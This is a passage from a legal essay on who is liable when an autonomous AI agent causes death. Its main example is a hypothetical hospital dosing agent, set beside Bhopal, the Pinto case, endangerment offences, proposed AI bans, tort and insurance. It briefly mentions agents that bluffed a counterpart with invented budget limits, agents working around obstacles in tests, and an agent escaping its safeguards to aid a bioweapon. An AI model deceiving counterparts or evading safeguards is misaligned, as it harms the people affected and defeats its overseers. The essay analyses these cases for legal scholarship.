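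The objection still has force as a point about evidence, because the less basis there was for a hope, the harder it is to believe that the defendant held it. The Corte di cassazione allows for this by telling judges to ask how a defendant became confident. Its example is a couple who refused life-saving treatment for their daughter because they thought it sinful, but hoped that the authorities would impose it. Espenhahn, too, had some basis for hope, since the workers had put out every earlier fire. The hospital's chief executive could not point to anyone similar, because no human checks the doses. The defence would have to rely on the agent's own record, which would no longer support it once the agent had killed a patient in the way the engineer had described.

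### Bhopal and the Ford Pinto

On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal. The Supreme Court of India's *Keshub Mahindra vs. State of Madhya Pradesh* (1996) put the death toll at 3,828. Prosecutors charged Keshub Mahindra, the chairman of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, and other managers with culpable homicide, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years and required proof that they knew their act was likely to cause death.

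They had considerable evidence about the state of the plant. In 1982 a team of experts from the American parent company had warned that toxic material could be released and noted that gas-cleaning equipment might contaminate a feed tank. According to the charge sheet, the tank that later leaked had not held its pressure since October 1984. Its temperature gauge could read no higher than 25°C, in a city where the air could reach 40°C. The plant was losing money, and the company was working out what it would cost to move it out of India, which the prosecution took as a sign that managers had lost interest in running it safely. The defence could answer that the 1982 team had also declared itself "very impressed" with the quality of operation.

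In 1996 the Supreme Court of India struck out the homicide charges before trial. It held that running a factory with official permission is not a crime, and that even if the plant was defective, nothing suggested the managers knew that operating it that night was likely to kill anyone. It substituted the offence of causing death by a rash or negligent act, which carried a maximum sentence of two years. A court in Bhopal convicted Mahindra and several others of that offence in 2010. When prosecutors tried to revive the heavier charge, the Supreme Court noted that its 1996 decision had concerned only the material available when the trial court framed the charges, but it refused to reopen the case.

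The Bhopal precedent seems generous to AI deployers, since a company could run a licensed agent with known defects and deny knowing that it was likely to kill on the day it did. But India's test of likely death is harder to meet than the German test for conditional intent. The judges' reasoning is also thin, because they considered only the night of the leak and did not ask what the managers had known during the two years in which warnings went unanswered. The two-year maximum sentence for thousands of deaths is a reason to doubt that the lesser offence was adequate.

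Ford's acquittal in Indiana is weaker support for this view than it first appears. On 10 August 1978 three teenagers, Judy, Lyn and Donna Ulrich, were driving a 1973 Pinto near Goshen. They had just filled the tank, and according to WRTV's *1980* (2020), Judy had slowed down to check the petrol cap when a van hit the car from behind. A month later a grand jury indicted Ford, applying existing homicide law to behaviour that, according to *Corporate Homicide*, had formerly been exempt. Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles because of the danger of local prejudice, according to the law professor Richard Epstein.

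Just Security reads the verdict as a sign that the bar for corporate recklessness is high. However, *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) explains that the judge confined the issue to whether Ford had been too slow with its recall in the 41 days before the crash, so the jury never had to decide whether selling a car with a dangerous fuel tank was reckless. The jurors acquitted after days of deliberation, and some said afterwards that they thought Ford negligent but not guilty under the homicide statute. Tracing and repairing cars already on the road takes weeks, whereas a deployer can often switch off an agent within minutes, so 41 days of inaction by a deployer would look much worse.

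Becker, Jipson and Bruce (2002) interviewed 22 participants and observers about twenty years after the case for *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited*. They concluded that the prosecution had influenced the development of corporate liability despite the acquittal.

### Permissible risk and the safer machine

Some deployers may not even be negligent. Lawmakers know that motor traffic will kill people, but they allow it because people need to travel, and they set speed limits and vehicle standards to reduce the danger. German lawyers call the remaining danger "permissible risk". A driver who follows the rules but kills a child who runs out from between parked cars has committed no crime.

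Kızılırmak asks whether the risky activities of AI systems with large social benefits can be permissible in the same sense, so that nobody is liable when one of them does harm. The best argument that they can be rests on a comparison between the system and the people it replaces. If an agent makes fewer fatal dosing errors than tired doctors do, a hospital that refuses to use it will lose patients it could have saved. Prosecuting the deployer over a patient's death would punish a decision that reduced deaths overall. Kızılırmak even asks whether failing to use such a system might breach the duty of care.

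This argument has limits. Permissible risk is the danger left over after reasonable precautions, so it doesn't cover a danger that a cheap fix would have removed. A carmaker that makes its cars safer with airbags still has to fit proper brakes. Likewise, the hospital's chief executive would still have to justify running the agent without a pharmacist. An agent can also be safer on average but much more dangerous for one group, such as newborns. Finally, the deployer must have had evidence of the benefit when it launched the agent, because a lucky safety record can't justify the decision afterwards.

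Unusual errors are harder to fit into the doctrine. Society has had a century to get used to the ways drivers kill people, but little time to decide whether to tolerate an agent that outperforms doctors overall yet sometimes makes a mistake no doctor would make. Technical standards could eventually settle this question for particular uses. Kızılırmak treats compliance with such standards as an indicator that someone has met the duty of care, not as a guarantee of immunity.

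### Gross negligence manslaughter in England

Negligence can be a serious crime in English law, where gross negligence manslaughter carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment even though it requires no awareness of the danger. The prosecution must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death at the time. The jury must also find the breach so bad that it deserves to be a crime.

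In the leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice for several minutes that his patient's oxygen tube had come loose. The House of Lords upheld his conviction even though he had never realised that the patient was in danger. An executive could likewise be guilty after missing a warning that any competent executive would have understood. The hospital's chief executive did read the warning, which makes guilt easier to prove, but the defence would argue that one chance in a million is not a serious risk of death.

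*R v Rose* (2017) is more awkward for a prosecutor. An optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of a dangerous build-up of fluid in his brain. He died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly. By analogy, a deployer that never ran a safety test might escape conviction if nothing else had already revealed the danger, while one that ran the test and misread the result would be easier to convict.

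### When negligence does not fit either

So far the fallback has been a conviction for negligence, but Giannini and Kwik (2023) argue in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* that this can fail too. They use "negligence failures" for situations in which a court could not fairly blame anyone for harm done by AI on the basis of risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness. Most of their examples involve automated cars.

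A driver with defective brakes can easily foresee a crash, but the owner of an automated car can hardly foresee that a reflection from a rooftop will briefly confuse it. Its programmers can't write a rule for every such event either, and systems that keep learning after release are even less predictable. Giannini and Kwik repeat an example from Matthias in which a pet robot learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child.

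The question disputed in Germany, how specific a known risk must be, also arises here. Giannini and Kwik distinguish a general sense that "something might go wrong" from foreseeing a type of harm, such as hitting a pedestrian, and from foreseeing harm to a particular family. If the law requires more than the general sense, a developer who released a system knowing it could fail in ways not yet identified may escape conviction. Giannini and Kwik also quote the legal scholar Rebecca Williams, who warned the House of Lords that people have "a great incentive" to avoid finding out what a machine-learning system is doing, an incentive that *Rose* would strengthen in England.

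The remaining difficulties concern control and the number of people involved. Human supervisors may have too little time to react, and people who only watch a machine become inattentive. The causes of a crash might also lie further back, in careless data labelling, a programmer's oversight, a lazy quality check, a faulty sensor and a board that wanted quick profits. Each person involved could say that nobody in their position would have foreseen a death half a year later.

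These arguments are strongest for users and for surprises that no test would have revealed. Giannini and Kwik, writing in 2022, also expected the systems they discussed to remain limited to one or a few tasks. An agent that can take on almost any task can fail in more ways, which makes the particular failure harder to foresee. But a company that has watched its agent work around obstacles in tests knows more about the agent than a car owner knows about reflections. The arguments have little force in the hospital case, because an engineer identified the danger and proposed a remedy, and one person turned it down. If that engineer had never written about the danger, and the fatal dose had come from several small mistakes in different departments, a court might find that nobody was even negligent.

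## The view that new offences or civil liability should do the work instead

A prosecutor cannot use homicide law until somebody has died, and must then connect the death to what a particular person did and knew. That may be impossible if a fatal dose came from several small mistakes in different departments. Some scholars and legislators would therefore make it a crime to deploy a dangerous agent, whether or not it kills anyone. Others would make the company pay for deaths regardless of fault, expecting this to make companies take more care.

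### Punishing the danger instead of the death

A drunk driver commits a crime even if he gets home without hitting anybody. Lawyers call this an endangerment offence, because the crime is complete as soon as the danger exists.

In the hospital case, the police could act once the chief executive had refused the pharmacist and kept the agent running, without waiting for a patient to die. The prosecutor would not have to prove that a pharmacist would have caught the fatal dose, or that the dose killed a patient who was already very ill. Supporters also think this is fairer. If two companies run equally dangerous agents for a year and only one has a patient who dies, their executives have made the same decision, and it is odd that one should face prison and the other nothing.

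General offences of endangerment already exist in many countries, and the American and French versions differ in a way that matters for AI.

| | Model Penal Code, section 211.2 | French Penal Code, article 223-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Anything that "places or may place" another person in danger | Breaking a specific safety duty found in a statute or regulation |
| Danger | Death or serious bodily injury | Direct exposure to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability |
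| Mental state | Recklessness | A manifestly deliberate breach of the duty |
| Longest prison term | One year | One year |

The American offence covers any kind of dangerous conduct, including kinds that no legislator has thought of. Larry Feingold, who filled his Manhattan apartment with gas, ended up with a conviction for New York's version of it although nobody else was seriously hurt. Under section 211.2, the prosecutor need not prove a death or its cause, but must still prove recklessness. The chief executive could argue, as in a manslaughter trial, that one fatal error in a million orders is not a substantial risk, or that the agent's benefits justified it.

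A French prosecutor need only show that the chief executive deliberately broke a safety rule and thereby exposed someone to an immediate risk of death, whatever he thought about patients dying. French judges have read "immediate" broadly. In 2017 the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld a conviction over building work in Corsica that had released asbestos dust, although asbestos usually takes decades to cause disease.

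This charge is difficult to bring because French courts require the breach of a precise duty that leaves no room for personal judgement, so a general obligation to be careful does not count. In 2024 the Cour de cassation threw out the charge against the cement company Lafarge, which had kept a plant in Syria running during the civil war, because the French workplace rules the charge relied on did not cover the Syrian employees. If a regulation required a pharmacist to check every dose that an AI agent sets, the hospital's chief executive would be at serious risk of conviction in France. Without such a rule, he would probably be safe from this charge, however alarming the engineer's request was.

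### What a special AI offence would forbid

In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, the Greek criminal lawyer Sachoulidou (2024) considers an offence designed for AI, because an AI system's unpredictability can defeat charges based on either intent or negligence. Drawing on the German scholar Eric Hilgendorf, she describes the offence as creating or maintaining a source of danger by releasing an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and without sufficient safeguards.

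Sachoulidou compares this offence with the doctrine of permissible risk, which she finds hard to apply to AI because legislators still have little basis for deciding how much danger to allow. She calls both solutions imperfect but favours regulating first and using criminal law once there are standards to enforce.

She also raises the main objections to her own proposal. An offence aimed at learning might discourage developers from building systems that improve with use. It might also lead to over-criminalisation, when criminal law is supposed to be a last resort. It is also unclear whether EU countries or the EU itself should write the offence. EU countries normally make their own criminal law, but most do not produce AI systems and may lack the expertise. The EU has only limited powers to harmonise criminal law.

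A more practical problem is that "unlimited learning possibilities" describes the wrong danger for many of today's agents. Developers usually fix a model's internal parameters before release, so the hospital agent may learn nothing from its patients. It is dangerous because it can act on its own decisions with nobody checking them. "Sufficient safeguards" fits the case better but is vague. A criminal statute ought to tell people in advance what they may not do, and a company cannot tell from this phrase whether it needs a pharmacist to check every dose, one dose in a hundred or only doses for newborns. Legislators could address this by referring to technical standards, but Sachoulidou notes that industry helps write them and may care more about costs than safety.

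In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch asked whether a legal system could convict an AI itself when it does something criminal and no human is sufficiently to blame. They found the idea coherent, since the law already convicts companies, but concluded that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. They preferred modest changes to the law that applies to people, including punishing individuals for irresponsible design, testing or operation. They also proposed requiring certain AI systems to have a "Responsible Person", whom the law identifies in advance and holds responsible for supervising the system.

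This would help in cases of many small mistakes. The prosecutor would no longer have to search five departments for a guilty mind, because one person would have had the duty to make sure the departments worked together. But companies might give the job to someone with a title and no power. A Responsible Person who asked for a pharmacist and was overruled by the chief executive should not go to prison in the chief executive's place, so the duty would have to fall on someone who can stop the agent. Abbott and Sarch were themselves wary of making this person criminally liable without fault, and thought civil liability more suitable.

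Krook is less cautious and proposes strict criminal liability for developers whose agents create systemic risks, meaning risks of large and possibly irreversible harm to a whole society or its infrastructure. His model is pollution law, under which a chemical company can be guilty of letting poison into a river even if it took care. A developer whose agent escaped its safeguards and helped someone make a biological weapon would be guilty in the same way. He also suggests borrowing from Australian law, in which a court can find a corporation's state of mind in its systems and policies.

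Krook proposes that users face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and a separate offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. He compares a person who lets an agent loose to the keeper of an animal under the English Animals Act 1971. The Act makes the keeper of a tiger liable whatever he knew, because tigers belong to a dangerous species. The keeper of a dog is liable only in narrower circumstances, which include knowing about the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. Most agents are more like dogs than tigers, so liability on this model would often still depend on what the user knew. The Act also only requires keepers to pay compensation, so a criminal offence would go well beyond it.

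The usual objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes people who did nothing blameworthy. If a developer has used every known safeguard and a user still finds a way round them, the only lesson the developer can draw from a conviction is not to release the product. Krook concedes part of this: people still find ways round safeguards after many years of research, and developers may already be doing what they can. He replies that strict liability encourages vigilance where a disaster would be intolerable. That is a respectable argument for fining a company, but a much weaker one for imprisoning an engineer. A strict offence with a due-diligence defence would preserve most of the incentive while sparing people who took proper care.

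### The British offence of misleading the regulator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a narrower offence, committed when a company gives false or misleading safety information or withholds safety information it should have provided. The regulator depends heavily on what the company tells it because the Act requires a company to be responsible for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or fourteen if the offence is aggravated by a death or serious injury. A manager whom the company has nominated to answer for its information can also be liable.

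The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission designed this scheme in a 2022 joint report. They wanted the aggravated offence to apply where the false or missing information concerned an increased risk of the type of incident that later happened. A prosecutor would then not have to prove that an honest report would have saved the victim, which would require guessing how the regulator would have responded.

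These offences have no practical effect yet. The government has been introducing the Act in stages and plans to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

An offence of this kind avoids much of the vagueness problem, because a jury can decide whether a company hid a test result without deciding how safe a car ought to be. It also gives careful companies some protection. If the hospital company had a similar duty and sent the engineer's request to a regulator, it would commit no offence, and the regulator could require a pharmacist. If it told the regulator that nobody had raised any concerns, it would be guilty even before a patient died.

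But an honest company can run a very dangerous agent. The British model works only where a regulator has the power to refuse permission and the expertise to understand the information it is given. Cars have long had such regulators, but companies can deploy many kinds of AI agent without anyone's permission.

### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI takes part in a crime. His office was already conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Liability could extend to businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring.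 A court could also suspend a company's activity in the state (Reynolds, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*, 2026).

Uthmeier told reporters that the proposal was "not a ban on AI". He argues that a chatbot that helps a killer choose the time and place is more than a passive tool, and that the company earning money from it should not be able to disclaim responsibility. The legislature will not consider a bill before its regular session in March 2027 unless somebody calls a special session.

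The Capitolist notes that Uthmeier's office released no full text and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. If the final bill required no knowledge, a distributor could be guilty because a user had lied to a chatbot about why he wanted some information. If it required the company to want the crime to succeed, it would add little to the existing law on accomplices. A recklessness standard would be new and defensible, because it would cover a company that knew its chatbot helped people plan attacks and left it unchanged for no good reason.

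Even then, the proposal would miss many of the deaths an autonomous agent might cause. It applies when an AI product participates in a crime. In the hospital case, nobody commits a crime when the agent sets the dose, because the doctor has done nothing wrong and the agent cannot commit a crime. Another part of Uthmeier's plan, on chatbots that give medical advice without a licence, might come closer to covering this case.

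### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most severe proposal on 23 September 2026. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals who try to violate or circumvent the prohibitions. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

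The bill applies the same theory as a ban on home-made nuclear weapons. Nobody has to prove that such a weapon endangered a particular person, because the legislature has already banned private citizens from having one. German lawyers call this abstract endangerment, unlike the French offence, which requires a real risk to somebody. Drunk driving is a familiar example, because it is an offence even on an empty road. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and thinks it irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders say they are losing control.

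An offence that requires no proof of danger needs a precise definition of what it forbids, and the bill's definitions are weak. It defines superintelligence to cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The strongest public models arguably meet that description already. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The agents in Gervais and Nay's experiment invented budget ceilings while haggling over a software licence. They were bluffing another agent, but nothing suggests that they could not have bluffed a human buyer. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues more generally that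 AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban.

Supporters could reply that a ban on dangerous research must begin before the danger has fully developed, and that the new department could define the banned research more precisely. That is a reasonable answer for licensing rules, but less so for a crime carrying 20 years in prison, because an engineer needs to know what is banned before starting work.

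Some people who share the sponsors' worries also oppose the ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, but considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

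Someone who ran the hospital agent would probably not be liable under this bill unless the underlying model was illegal. The bill addresses what a system could do to humanity, and a dosing agent can kill patients without being especially intelligent.

### Making the company pay

Supporters of civil liability argue that companies respond to costs. In a civil case, the victim's family does not have to prove what the chief executive accepted or foresaw, and usually has to show only that its version of events is more likely than not. If the damages are high enough, the company will look for ways to prevent further deaths that cost less than paying again.

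The hospital case shows why the amount of compensation matters. At $1 million a death, paying compensation would be cheaper than hiring the pharmacists. Above $1.5 million, hiring them would save money, so the chief executive would have reason to do it without the threat of prison.

The calculation also assumes that every victim's family finds out and sues. Families often cannot tell a dosing error from the illness that brought the patient into hospital. If only half of the fatal errors were discovered, the company would have to expect to pay $3 million for each of those, or the pharmacists would again look too expensive.

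Lawyers disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness. Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can cover harm caused by AI agents even though they act autonomously. Courts have long dealt with harm done by people and things whose behaviour nobody could fully predict. On this view, judges don't need to understand each of an agent's decisions to ask whether a company acted reasonably in deploying and supervising it.

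Hawthorne, however, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for companies and users if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. A careful company would owe nothing for the remaining harm, so victims would bear the losses from a product that others profit from. The company would also have little reason to ask whether it should run the agent at all, because reasonable care would be enough to avoid liability.

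Strict liability resolves both points, and the objection about blame is much weaker here than in criminal law. A court that orders a careful company to compensate a family is deciding who should bear the loss, without labelling anyone a killer.

The EU already has strict liability for defective products, and has just updated it for software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes AI systems. The victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer may be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it still controls the product,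 for instance through updates. The European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw a separate proposal to ease fault-based claims over AI.

The Directive would help a patient's family sue the company behind the hospital agent, but it has two significant gaps. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so it would not normally cover a hospital that merely uses someone else's agent. Manufacturers may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and they would rely on this defence when an agent failed in a way no test could have shown. Member states can remove the defence.

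### Paying for a catastrophe

Compensation works badly for very large disasters. A company worth $100 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Economists call a company judgment-proof for damage beyond what it can pay, and this leaves it with too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes. A severe enough disaster may also leave no courts to award damages.

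In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from the dangerous features of advanced AI. He would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

Suppose a certain kind of failure has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which no court could collect afterwards, and will probably also lead to $50 million of ordinary claims. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion. To make the developer pay the full expected cost of the risk it was running, courts would have to add $20 of punitive damages to every $1 of compensation for the ordinary claims. A family with a $2 million claim would receive another $40 million.

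American courts could not do this under current law. Juries may usually award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, let alone for harm that has not happened yet. Weil recognises that his proposal needs changes in the law. The award would also be hard to calculate. Nobody knows whether the chance of a given catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and the award would change a hundredfold depending on which figure the jury chose.

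The Ford Pinto cases give some support to the view that civil courts can punish where criminal courts will not. In a Californian case about a different crash, a jury in 1978 ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to a badly burned boy. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. Critics of civil liability can fairly say that a company as large as Ford could treat the reduced sum as an ordinary business expense.

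Criminal fines have the same problem, since a company can budget for those too. Florida's monitoring and suspension powers are a better answer than larger fines because they take decisions away from the company. A prison sentence is even harder for an executive to pass on to shareholders, which is one reason supporters of criminal liability do not want to rely on civil courts alone.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance against the harm they might cause. An insurer has its own money at stake and can refuse cover, or charge much more for it, until the company adds a safeguard. In the hospital case, an insurer that read the engineer's request might have insisted on the pharmacist. But insurers set prices from past losses, and autonomous agents have caused few so far. One faulty model can also produce thousands of claims on the same day. The *Financial Times* reported in November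 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Since 1957 American law has required reactor operators to buy private insurance, and they must now also contribute to a shared fund if there is a serious accident. Together these would provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at about that level, so the public bears the risk of greater losses. Reactors must also be licensed and inspected, and insurance is not treated as a substitute for this.

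The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why a sensible system might need both civil liability and regulation. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because it leaves them to find the cheapest precaution. Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or is likely to escape being sued. AI developers fit both descriptions, because they know far more about their systems than any regulator does and some could cause more harm than they can pay for. This favours civil liability for the occasional dosing error and compulsory safety rules for anything that could kill on a large scale.

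Another objection to relying on compensation is that it implies a company may cause deaths as long as it pays for them, and a company that pays for every death may reasonably think it has met its obligations. That is tolerable when an agent makes one fatal error in a million orders and saves more patients than it kills. Few people would accept it if a company knowingly left an agent on a neonatal ward where it gave one baby in twenty a fatal dose, even if the company paid every family in full.

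## How likely a death must be, and whether expected deaths across all users count

The hospital company estimates that its agent makes one fatal error per million orders. Most people would accept that risk for a single dose, but the chief executive who refused to pay for pharmacists could expect about two patients to die each year across all orders. No general rule of homicide law settles whether a court should use the risk per order or the expected deaths per year.

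### One estimate, several probabilities

The expected number of deaths is the number of orders multiplied by the risk per order, so 2 million orders a year at a one-in-a-million risk give two expected deaths a year. Each order has a 0.999999 probability of passing without a fatal error, so the probability of no deaths in a year is 0.999999 raised to the power of 2 million, which is almost exactly e<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5%. The probability of at least one death is therefore about 86%.

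The table applies the same calculation to other units, assuming ten orders per hospital stay and 20,000 orders a year at one hospital.

| What the court looks at | Orders | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One patient's stay | 10 | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One hospital for a year | 20,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| The whole service for a year | 2 million | 2 | 86% |
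| The whole service for five years | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row, but the risk in the first two rows is far too small to meet the Dutch considerable-chance test. The risk in the last row looks like the virtual certainty that English law requires for murder.

That last figure holds only if the estimated error rate is correct. If the chief executive thought the true rate was equally likely to be the estimate or a tenth of it, the chance of a death within five years would fall to about 82%. Honest doubt about an estimate can keep a defendant well short of certainty, however long the agent runs.

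The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. Errors by thousands of tired doctors roughly do, but every hospital may be running the same version of an agent, so one fault could affect them all at once. Suppose nearly all the danger came from a faulty update that would kill 20 patients in a day and was expected about once in ten years. The average would still be two deaths a year, but the chance of any death in a given year would be under 10%. A prosecutor who had to prove a high probability of death would have a weaker case, although the deployment would be no safer.

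There is a good argument for adding up the risk across the whole service. Homicide offences generally refer to the death of a person, without requiring that the defendant could have identified the victim. The chief executive also made one decision covering every order, rather than placing any himself, and it seems natural to measure the danger of a decision by everything it covered. That would be a year's orders if the company reviewed its safeguards every January, and more if nobody planned to review them again. The main argument against adding up the risk is that it makes guilt depend on the size of the business.

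### Why a builder is not treated as a knowing killer

Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, discusses a builder in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) who starts a very large project knowing from experience that some workers will die, even if the site is well run. The Model Penal Code treats practical certainty of a result as knowledge, and knowingly causing a death is murder, but people generally don't consider the builder a murderer.

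Simons distinguishes individualised knowledge from statistical knowledge. A person has individualised knowledge if he knows that his act will harm a particular person or somebody in a small group. He has statistical knowledge if he knows only that an activity will harm someone once enough people are exposed to it for long enough. Simons argues that statistical knowledge does not normally deserve the special condemnation that the law reserves for knowing harm. The American Law Institute's Restatement of tort law would similarly limit the equivalent rule for compensation claims to cases where the person knows he will harm a particular victim or someone in a small class of potential victims in a localised area.

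Suppose a large builder expects four deaths on its projects over ten years, which makes at least one death 98% likely. Ten smaller firms together do the same amount of work with equal care. Each expects 0.4 deaths, so each has a 33% chance of at least one. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, only the large builder would be a knowing killer, although its workers are no less safe. A company could also avoid being treated as one by dividing itself up. If the hospital business split into twenty subsidiaries, each would have about a 10% chance of a death every year.

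Another reason to treat the builder differently is that his project may be justified. Someone who is practically certain that he is about to kill a particular person can hardly ever justify going ahead, so it makes sense for the law to presume the worst of him. Large building projects need a more open-minded assessment, because people need bridges and hospitals, and no known method of building them is perfectly safe.

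But the builder's ignorance of who will die can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a speculator poisons one of a million bottles of a soft drink to lower the manufacturer's share price. He is a murderer even though he doesn't know who will buy the bottle and each customer's risk is one in a million, the same as a patient's risk from a single order. He differs from the builder because he committed a single wrongful act and had no legitimate reason to expose anyone to the danger.

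An AI deployer can resemble either the builder or the poisoner. The builder's workers know that construction is dangerous and are paid for it, while the hospital's patients may not know that nobody checks the agent's doses. The builder's four deaths are those that remain after reasonable precautions, whereas the chief executive rejected one. Unlike the poisoner, though, he was running a lawful service that helps patients.

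Simons's argument is weakest where the potential victims are few and in one place. In the neonatal version of the case, the agent gave a fatal dose to one newborn in twenty. If the ward treated 60 newborns a month, the chance of at least one death that month would be about 95%, and with 100 newborns it would be over 99%. An executive who knew this would have something close to individualised knowledge, even without knowing any baby's name.

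On the original facts, the argument probably protects the chief executive from a charge of knowing killing, but it helps him much less against a charge of recklessness. A court deciding whether a risk was justified can count all 2 million orders without being unfair to large companies, because it can count their benefits too.

### A human baseline of four deaths a year

Suppose that before the hospitals bought the agent, their doctors and pharmacists made four fatal dosing errors a year on the same number of orders. The chief executive could expect the agent to kill about two patients a year, but would have expected four deaths without it. A prosecutor would struggle to call the deployment itself unjustifiable. The chance of at least one death in a year is 86% with the agent, but it was 98% under the old system.

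Now suppose that a pharmacist's check would catch both of the agent's fatal errors. The expected deaths are then four under the old system, two with the agent alone, and none with the agent and the check. The chief executive chose the agent alone. Its benefit over the old system justifies using it, but does not justify leaving out the check, because the hospitals could have had both. If the check takes a minute and costs about $1.5 million for each death prevented, as calculated earlier, refusing it looks unjustifiable. The doctrine of permissible risk leads to a similar answer in German law.

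The answer would be different if the check took time to set up. Suppose the company needed six months to hire the pharmacists. Over that period, two deaths would be expected under the old system and one if the agent ran unchecked. Launching at once and adding the check later would be the safest course, and a prosecutor would have little basis for objecting to it. The chief executive can't rely on this argument, because he never intended to add the check.

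An average can also hide a change in who dies. If the doctors' four victims were mostly elderly patients on several drugs, and the agent's two were newborns, whom doctors almost never misdosed, the agent would have saved some patients by endangering others. Using the agent may still be worthwhile, but the added danger to newborns gives the company a specific reason to check their doses, which would be much cheaper than checking everyone's.

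The comparison with the doctors may also be unreliable, because the numbers are small. If the agent were no better than the doctors and its true average were four deaths a year, it would still have two or fewer deaths in about 24% of years. One good year is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safer.

### What 100,000 clean tests establish

Most companies will point to testing instead. Suppose the hospital company had run the agent on 100,000 test orders and found no lethal error. An agent that makes ten lethal errors per million orders would still pass that test about 37% of the time, and one that makes 30 per million would pass about 5% of the time.

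Statisticians call that last figure the 95% upper bound because any higher rate would have produced at least one lethal error in more than 95% of such tests. It is the error rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>100,000</sup> = 0.05, which is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials, or 30 per million here. At that rate, 2 million real orders a year would mean 60 deaths a year.

A prosecutor could not use this upper bound to show that the chief executive expected 60 deaths, because it is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test, and the true rate may be far lower. But the test also gives the company little basis for claiming that it knew the rate was one per million. The company would need about 3 million orders without a lethal error, or eighteen months of normal operation, to lower the bound to that level.

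The company may instead have based its estimate on nonlethal errors. If the test had produced 100 overdoses, none of them fatal, and doctors knew that about one in a thousand overdoses of this kind is fatal, the company could sensibly have estimated one lethal error per million. But the same test results would be evidence that the company knew about the danger, because it had seen the agent make the dangerous mistake 100 times.

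Test orders can also be easier than real ones. If hardly any were for newborns, even 3 million test orders would reveal little about the risk in the neonatal ward. A chief executive might honestly trust the result if he didn't know this, but he would have a much weaker defence if his engineers had told him.

### Whether lay people can separate knowledge from recklessness

In an American trial, jurors would have to decide whether the chief executive was practically certain of a death or only aware of a substantial risk. Researchers have tested whether ordinary people can make this distinction.

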